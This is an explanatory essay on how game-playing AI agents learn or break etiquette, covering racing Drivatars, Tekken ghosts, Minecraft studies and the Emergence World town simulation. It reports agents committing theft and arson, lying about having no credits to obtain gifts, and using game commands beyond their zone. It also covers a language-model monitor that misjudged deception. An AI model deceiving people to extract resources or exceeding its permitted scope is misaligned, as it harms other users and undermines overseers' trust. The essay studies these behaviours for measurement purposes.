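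Sophy also started from scratch, according to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car*, but it had contact penalties and human testers to correct it. Its conduct in the October 2021 races shows that an agent can learn to race acceptably without copying anyone. Turn 10's task was harder in one respect, because its controller had to work for every combination of car and track in the game, while the 2021 Sophy raced on three tracks.

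### The disputed origins of Bowie Knife99

The most notorious Drivatar in Forza Horizon 6, which Playground Games released in May 2026, is Bowie Knife99. A week after the launch, Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* reported that Bowie Knife99 routinely rammed players and that clips of it were all over social media. Xbox's UK account wished everyone except Bowie Knife99 a happy bank holiday.

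Many people thought the Forza Horizon 6 AI driver BowieKnife99 had learned its bad manners from a person. ABP Live's *This Forza Horizon 6 AI Driver Has Already Crashed More Cars* (2026), drawing on a Kotaku report, says that the game logs how aggressively people drive and builds copies of them, and that the player copied here apparently enjoyed chaos. Nobody had confirmed who that player was. Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* says instead that many Drivatars are based on real players but the developers coded in others, including this one. Game Industry Library's *How Forza rebuilt their Drivatar AI system* says that the game's Drivatars learned from scratch by reinforcement learning and took only their names and liveries from players. That summary is unsigned, but it fits what Turn 10 said about its own game in 2023.

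If Bowie Knife99 copies a person, imitation passed on that person's bad manners. If developers wrote it as a villain, its behavior isn't evidence about imitation. If it learned from scratch, it would be another agent that became aggressive without a human example, like the Sophy agents that crashed into opponents in June 2021. The name above the car doesn't show which of these three accounts is right, because the car could have a player's name under any of them. PC Gamer's *Forza Horizon 6 players are being terrorised by the plague* says only that many Drivatars have names based on players, developers or influential accounts.

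The clips don't prove that Bowie Knife99 drives worse than other Drivatars. The number of clips of a car depends on how often it rams people and how many races it enters. If Bowie Knife99 appeared in one race in five and another Drivatar in one race in a thousand, Bowie Knife99 would appear in 200 times as many clips even if both drove identically. Once players knew the name, they would also be more likely to record and share what it did. Playground Games could settle this by publishing each Drivatar's ramming rate per race.

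The studio's first response, quoted in Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026), dealt mainly with speed. It acknowledged complaints that opponents were sometimes too fast and said the studio was investigating, although fans had also complained about aggression. A later patch rebalanced the difficulty and fixed an issue with Drivatars' behaviour at the start of a race. PC Gamer's *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage* expressed hope that the fix would make them less likely to hit players side-on at the start line. Some of the ramming may therefore have come from a software fault rather than poor etiquette.

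Players posted clips of themselves running Bowie Knife99 off the road. If the game does learn from players, it may have learned from these attacks too. The Windows Central writer hoped the studio would leave Bowie Knife99 as it was, because he enjoyed seeing the community unite against a common enemy. Some players may prefer an entertaining villain to a polite rival in a casual game.

### Taunts in fighting games

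Fighting games offer a cleaner test, because some bad manners in them have no competitive use. In Tekken 8, players can fight a "ghost", an AI opponent modelled on a particular person. Bandai Namco says on its *TEKKEN 8* page that ghosts mimic a player's "behavior and quirks" as well as fighting style. Siliconera reports that the game automatically feeds ghosts data from online matches and from Arcade Quest, a single-player mode.

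Tekken 8's AI ghosts seem to copy players' faults as readily as their skills. In Dot Esports' *AI Learning in Tekken 8 is built to make you a better* player, a writer who tried the game early says his ghost repeated his mistakes, which helped him notice and correct them. Buzzaria's *Tekken 8 players are already training AI characters to teabag*, an anonymous repost of a press article, reports that players were also training their ghosts to "teabag", or crouch repeatedly over a beaten opponent as an insult. It doesn't say how often ghosts did this, or whether they picked it up from players who weren't trying to teach it.

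A ghost that teabags, or crouches over a defeated opponent, almost certainly learned it from a person. An agent trained only to win has no reason to learn it, because the opponent has already lost. Ramming sometimes gains a place, so an agent can learn it from human examples or from training to win.

The insult also matters more to some opponents than to others. A player who fights his own ghost sees only his own bad habit. But Bandai Namco also lets players fight other people's ghosts in the same online lobby, so a stranger may receive a taunt that the ghost's owner made as a joke between friends.

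### Building in a village without harming it

Researchers using Minecraft have asked human judges directly about an agent's conduct. The MineRL BASALT competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required agents to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a house, all tasks that are hard to score automatically. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), a competing team's paper, explains that the game gave no reward signal, so each task was defined only by a written description.

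The organisers started with imitation. In 2021, they gave each team 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task, some of them incomplete, and code for training an agent by behavioural cloning. In 2022, they provided 600 hours of labelled demonstrations across the four tasks. That year's baseline was an agent that Baker and colleagues had pretrained on online videos and the organisers had trained further on each task. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes this set-up.

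The house task included an explicit standard of conduct. An agent started in or near a village with some building materials and had 12 minutes to build a house in the local style, in a suitable place, without harming the village. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the organisers' retrospective, gives examples of harm, including taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms and attacking villagers. Agents could reshape the ground to make space and break blocks they had misplaced.

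The judges answered questions about the agents' play, such as "Did the player harm the village?" They also had to say which player had chosen the better location, which house better matched the village's style and which player seemed more human-like. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset from the competition, reproduces the questions. The evaluation took about 274 hours of human time.

An agent trained only by imitation can learn etiquette only from demonstrations in which people followed it. If no demonstrator attacks a villager, the agent will rarely do so. But the recordings hardly cover what to do after wasting one's own materials, so an agent in that situation may take blocks from a neighbour's wall.

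To follow the rule about misplaced blocks, an agent needs to remember which blocks it placed. Removing a block from the player's own unfinished wall corrects a mistake, but removing an identical block from the house next door does damage, and the two actions can look the same on screen. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* reports that the pretrained agent had only a short window of past observations, which hindered its long-term planning. The same limit would make it hard for the agent to keep track of its own blocks.

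The agent may have learned different manners from its two sources of human data. Players in ordinary Minecraft videos can take a village's crops, and nobody told them to treat villages with care, whereas the competition's demonstrators had a task that prohibited harm. Comparing the agent's conduct in villages before and after the second stage of training would show how far a small set of careful examples can override habits learned from a much larger one.

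Harm to the village is also an incomplete measure, because an agent that wanders off and builds nothing does no damage. Suppose one agent starts building in 80 of 100 attempts and harms the village in 20 of them, while another starts building in 10 and harms the village in 5. The second harms the village less often overall, but it does so in half of its building attempts, compared with a quarter for the first. The other questions partly correct for this, since an agent with no house is unlikely to win on style or location. Combining all the answers could still rank a handsome house made from a neighbour's wall above a plain one that harmed nothing. Judges could avoid both problems by rating harm only among attempts that produced a house.

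Asking judges which agent is more human-like doesn't establish whether an agent did harm, because a judge who plays Minecraft might find an agent that raided a farm on its way to the building site very human. The villagers are also computer-controlled, and Forza's players treated computer-controlled opponents worse than they treated people. An agent that learned to respect a village from these recordings has learned how people treat computer-controlled characters when told to be careful, which may differ from how they would treat another player's house.

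### Adding training to win

Copying and training to win can be combined, so that an agent improves on its human examples without straying far from them. In road driving, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* combines self-play with a small amount of human data. One standard way to make such a combination is to reward the agent for good results and charge it for departing from a clone. For a single decision, it chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

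$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_h(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected reward after action $a$, $\pi_h(a)$ is the probability that the clone gives to it, and $\lambda$ sets the charge for departing from the clone. The best policy is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_h(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

The agent starts from what people do and makes each action more or less likely depending on how much reward it brings. As $\lambda$ goes from very large to very small, the agent shifts from imitating people to only trying to win.

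The formula shows which manners survive. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each habit is a choice to do something or not, and the third column gives the reward gained or lost by doing it.

| Habit | How often people do it | Effect on reward | How often the agent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving a rival, with no penalty in training | 2% | $+2\lambda$ | 13% |
| Shoving a rival, with a penalty in training | 2% | $-2\lambda$ | 0.3% |
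| Giving back a place after causing contact | 33% | $-2\lambda$ | 6% |
| Taunting a beaten opponent | 10% | 0 | 10% |

When an agent is trained both to imitate people and to win, habits that don't hurt its chances of winning, such as taunting, stay exactly as common as they were among the people it copied. It mostly drops courtesies that would lose it a place. If nothing penalises shoving, it shoves over six times as often as those people did, which makes it worse to play against than an agent trained only to imitate.

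The advantage of this approach is that it rules out moves that people never make. If $\pi_h(a)$ is zero, $\pi(a)$ is also zero, however much the move would gain. This could have kept Sophy out of some of the strange collisions that its early reward functions failed to penalise, provided that no driver in the data had caused them.

The protection is weaker for moves that consist of ordinary actions. Turning across a rival takes only normal steering inputs, each of which people use all the time. Suppose the manoeuvre lasts a second, with ten decisions, and people would make the required choice 30 per cent of the time at each. An agent that makes all ten deliberately pays a total charge of

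$$10\,\lambda\ln\frac{1}{0.3}\approx 12\lambda.$$

If turning across the rival gains more than $12\lambda$, training will favour it. Raising $\lambda$ can prevent this, but it also makes the agent drive more like the people in the recordings, including the ones who shove.

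## Griefing by agents in shared game worlds

Houses on an open server belong to human players, unlike the village in the BASALT competition, which belonged to computer-controlled characters. No steward reviews what happens to these houses, so players usually discover griefing when they return and find a wall missing. There is little evidence on how agents behave on such servers. Most of it comes from simulations in which every inhabitant was an agent, and the rest is news reports and anecdotes.

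### The same act, innocent or not

Breaking one's own block looks the same on screen as breaking a neighbour's, and a basic server log doesn't distinguish the two. Even a log that recorded who placed each block wouldn't show whether the neighbour had asked the player to clear the site, or whether the player had mistaken the neighbour's wall for a ruin that came with the map.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a case where consent is clear. Four agents built on Google's model entered a new world, instructed only to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They divided the work and recovered each other's items after deaths. When Minecraft players die, their items usually drop to the ground, where anyone can pick them up. Collecting them for a teammate is a favour, but a stranger on a public server who collected and kept them would be stealing. The four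 agents cooperated well, but there were no other players in their world for them to grief.

### A griefing rate

A server can count suspicious acts even if it can't interpret them. It first logs every act that destroys or takes something another player made, which means remembering who placed each block and who filled each chest. Researchers then divide the count by the hours the agent spent near others, and do the same for human players on the same server, because some communities treat raiding as half the fun. Finally, people who know the server judge a random sample of the logged acts, without being told which players were agents. If $N$ is the number of logged acts, $H$ the hours and $q$ the share of the sample that the judges call griefing, the rate is

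$$g=\frac{qN}{H}.$$

Suppose an agent has 40 logged acts in 50 hours and human players have 300 in 1,000 hours. The agent's raw rate is 0.8 an hour, against 0.3 for people. Judges then call 5 of 20 sampled agent acts griefing and 30 of 50 human ones. The agent's share is lower because most of its sampled acts involved abandoned sheds. Multiplying each raw rate by the share judged to be griefing gives corrected rates of 0.20 an hour for the agent and 0.18 for people. With only 20 judged acts, the agent's true share could plausibly be from 11 to 47 per cent, so its corrected rate might be anywhere from about half to about twice the human rate.

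If an agent's griefing rate is measured per hour spent near other players, those hours should include time near their buildings, since thieves prefer to steal when the owner is away. Hours alone in the wilderness should not count, or an agent could lower its rate by mining on a distant mountain between raids.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one act. The owner of a 40-block wall would see its removal as a single offence, but the log would record 40 entries. *AI trying to play Minecraft*, a first-person account reposted on a forum, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that shared a world and a house with several people. Whenever it brought things back to a chest in the house, it smashed the windows to get in and out, never using the door or breaking through a wall. One unverified account is weak evidence, but it illustrates the difficulty. The log would record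 many broken windows, yet judges might call the agent a nuisance rather than a griefer.

The same agent left holes in the landscape while gathering resources, and the writer often fell into them. The measure would not count these holes, because no player had built the ground the agent dug up.

### Paying tax in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), by the AI agent company Altera, tested whether Minecraft agents keep a shared rule. The researchers put 25 citizens, all driven by language models, in a world whose written constitution required them to deposit about 20 per cent of what they carried in a community chest as tax. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to make the deposit. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxation, and another ran a vote that could change the law halfway through the 20-minute run. The researchers left out police because they would have been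 complicated to build.

The citizens paid roughly 20 per cent anyway. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed level despite the campaigning. The agents therefore seem to have followed the written law, and lobbying seems to have affected their payments only by changing that law. Simpler agents without several modules, including the social ones, paid more after the midpoint whichever side the campaigners took.

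This is good evidence that agents can keep a stated rule without punishment. It is much weaker evidence about griefing, because the rule was explicit and a signal reminded agents of it at each deadline. The researchers also measured what went into the chest but report no count of what anyone took out, even though the temptation was to take things. In several runs, one agent with the role of guard chose to stand by the chests, so the chests were partly watched.

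*Project Sid* reports that its agents lacked vision and spatial reasoning and struggled to build, so they had few buildings to wreck. In a separate simulation with 500 agents, pranking became a popular theme in one town. The researchers counted keywords in the agents' goals, so the result doesn't show whether any agent actually played a prank.

### Theft and arson over fifteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of agents harming each other. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations. They needed energy to survive and could earn credits or give them away. Three of their roughly 120 tools let them punch another agent, steal up to 10 credits, or set fire to a building, which drove everyone out for four hours. The tool descriptions called all three actions illegal or criminal. Only the agents themselves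 could enforce the rules, by filing complaints at a police station and voting for sanctions.

The researchers ran the town five times with identical roles, rules and tools. In each of the first four runs, a different model drove all ten agents, and the fifth run mixed the four models. The rates below are the percentage of an agent's actions that were violations.

| Model | Rate among its own kind | Rate in the mixed world | Survivors among its own kind |
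|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5-mini's low rate is partly a sign of inactivity. Its agents cast no votes, gathered in few of the town's buildings and all died.

Rates per action also make talkative agents look better behaved. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora committed 114 violations in about 1,460 actions, or 7.8 per cent. A Claude agent called Kade took 4,122 actions in the same world. If Flora had talked and wandered enough to reach that total, the same 114 violations would have come to 2.8 per cent, though its neighbours would have been no better off. Measuring violations per hour avoids this problem.

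Kade's record shows why people need to look at the acts behind a count. In a world of only Claude agents, an agent with Kade's name and role committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, Flora twice burned down both Kade's home and the shared library. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those three acts account for the Claude agents' entire 0.04 per cent violation rate. A log would record two thefts, but a human judge might call them punishment, or at least retaliation, which many players would excuse.

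Akkil and colleagues interpret these figures as "normative drift", in which agents adopt the norms of those around them. They attribute the fall in Grok's rate to restraint learned from better-behaved agents. Retaliation may be a simpler explanation for much of the fall. On the first day of the all-Grok world, one agent punched another, the victim hit back within the minute, and about an hour later a third agent had joined in with threats and theft. Agents that don't hit back end such a chain early. On either explanation, an agent's griefing rate depends partly on how its neighbours behave, so researchers should test it in more than one community.

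There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. They come from one representative run of each world, although the researchers report that repeated runs gave broadly similar results. The mixed world had only three Grok agents, one of which committed nine of their ten violations. The agents ran on the vendors' cheaper models. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arsons, 28 in its table of violations and 56 in its account of the feud, without explaining the difference.

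### Taking by deception

The all-Claude world had no punches, thefts or fires, but it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed that it had credits. The victims gave willingly, so a log of thefts would not record these transfers. A griefing count should include gifts that players obtain through lies the server can check.

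Automatic detection of such lies worked badly. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions, then checked its accusations of deception against the ledger and other records. The checks supported 12 of the 28 accusations in the mixed world and 5 of the 16 in the all-Gemini world. Some of the rest were truthful reports of theft that the model had marked as fabrications, so penalties based on its output would have punished witnesses. The model also counted one lie told to five agents as five violations, so the 29 accusations in the all-Claude world came from about six episodes.

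### Who is to blame

People choose an agent's instructions and where it plays, so they are responsible for some of its misconduct. *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* describes a Minecraft agent whose prompt called it "Diamond Maximizer", an all-powerful god whose sole purpose was to produce diamonds. Early versions used game commands that changed areas outside the agent's zone and crashed the game. The developers fixed this by allowing only one command. If those changes had destroyed a stranger's house, most of the blame would have belonged to whoever wrote the prompt.

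Researchers can separate the effect of the instruction from that of the agent by changing one at a time. If the harm disappears when the same agent gets an ordinary instruction, the instruction caused it. If different agents behave differently under the same instruction, the agents matter too. Emergence World ran the second test and found large differences between models. But its wording may have encouraged crime, because the arson tool's description told agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model playing a character could take as permission. The Claude agents had the same description and burned nothing, so the wording can't be the whole cause. A rerun with a flat prohibition would show how much the wording contributed.

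#### Fortnite's Darth Vader

Griefing by an agent is harder to judge when players provoke it. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to Fortnite who could hold conversations in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with the approval of Jones's family, according to Disney. Google's Gemini and the voice company ElevenLabs supplied the technology (GamesRadar+, *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*). Players tried to make him misbehave. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that he cursed back at a player who had cursed at him. In another clip, he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic told a reporter that it had pushed a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes a post from the game's account saying that Vader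 had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens".

The players who baited Vader to get a clip share the blame with Epic, which put the character in front of the public, where somebody was bound to try. A useful count of offensive replies would separate responses to abuse from responses to ordinary remarks, since only the second kind would affect players who had done nothing to invite them.

Dark Horizons relays a more serious allegation, that Vader "eliminated players on the same side as him for calling him daddy". Killing teammates over an insult is griefing in the ordinary sense. But the site got the claim from a post cataloguing Vader's first day, and Epic's statements about its fixes concern what he said. The game's records of who eliminated whom could show whether the allegation is true.

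#### Learned bots in ranked matches

People were entirely to blame for the misuse of a bot called Nexto in Rocket League, a game of soccer played with cars. Hobbyist developers trained Nexto through about 250,000 hours of play against itself and estimated that it matched the top 1 per cent of players, according to *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League*. PC Gamer's *Psyonix unleashes 'banwave' against the Rocket League bot menace* describes it as built for fun and learning. In late 2022, cheaters began using it to play ranked matches for them.

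Nexto chased the ball and scored goals in matches, so its griefing rate as defined above would be zero. Opponents complained because they had agreed to play against people. The same bot is a welcome practice partner for someone who chose to face it. Psyonix, the game's developer, therefore punished the people involved by banning accounts that had used bots, as GameSpot's *Rocket League Dev Banned More Accounts Using Bots, Adding More Anti-Cheat Features* reports. Nexto's makers also took some responsibility, and planned to keep their next bot within a small group so that cheaters couldn't get it.

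### Ignoring ownership or misreading it

There are two main explanations for why an agent does harm that nobody asked for. One is that nothing in its training counts against the harm. Nexto's reward function covered things such as the car's speed, its distance from the ball and where it touched the ball, and apparently nothing about how other people experienced the match. Language models receive some training against harmful behaviour, but it is unclear how far that extends to a neighbour's windows in a game. The other explanation is that the harmful route is the shortest. The writer who lived with the window-smashing agent guessed that going through the glass took the fewest actions. Li and colleagues built their NormGym tests so that the shortest route always broke the hidden norm, and a planning program that ignored the norm completed every task and broke the norm every time.

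The other explanation is that the agent misjudges what belongs to whom. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge ownership as people do. It described 42 disputes, such as who owns a sword that one person forged from another's iron, and 108 people in China and 24 model configurations divided 100 points among the claimants. On average, the models' answers were about as similar to people's (0.698) as people's were to each other's (0.700). Griefing by such models is therefore unlikely to come from a general ignorance of property.

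The models split ownership more evenly than people did. With two claimants, their average evenness corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24, compared with 89 to 11 for humans. In one case, a person uncovers a piece of amber, a wave takes it before she can pick it up, and someone else later finds it. The human consensus gave the finder everything, while the models fell into two groups that gave the finder 40 or 70 points. An agent that thinks this way might see itself as part-owner of things it merely came across first, though nobody has tested whether such judgements affect what agents do in a game.

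The disputes also came with all the facts in writing, whereas an agent in a game has to work out from what it sees that a plain wooden chest belongs to somebody. One group gave the sword's maker 14 points and another gave him 70. The judges of a griefing sample could disagree in the same way about an agent that took a neighbour's iron and made something from it.

A few observations would help to tell the two explanations apart.

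| Observation | If the agent ignores ownership | If the agent misreads ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Owners put up signs with their names | It takes about as much as before | It takes much less |
| Owners come and go | It may take more when they are away | Their presence matters only as a clue to ownership |
| An owner explains that a chest was his | It carries on with the next chest | It returns the goods and checks before opening others |

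Signs are the easiest to test. If $g_0$ is the griefing rate without them and $g_1$ the rate with them, the share due to misreading is about

$$\frac{g_0-g_1}{g_0}.$$

NormGym offers a rough parallel because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested both with and without being told the norm. By the same formula, about 83 per cent of its failures came from not being told the norm. Even when told the norms about who may use shared things such as seats and doors, which are the closest to ownership, it failed about 15 per cent of tasks.

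Misreading ownership can't explain the violations in Emergence World. Its agents could read that stealing and arson were crimes each time they chose a tool, yet the all-Gemini world still had about one violation per 19 actions. *Project Sid* and Emergence World used different models and very different worlds, so they don't show which explanation matters more on a server full of people. Neither put its agents among human players. A test with signs on an ordinary Minecraft server would need little more than a willing community and the log.
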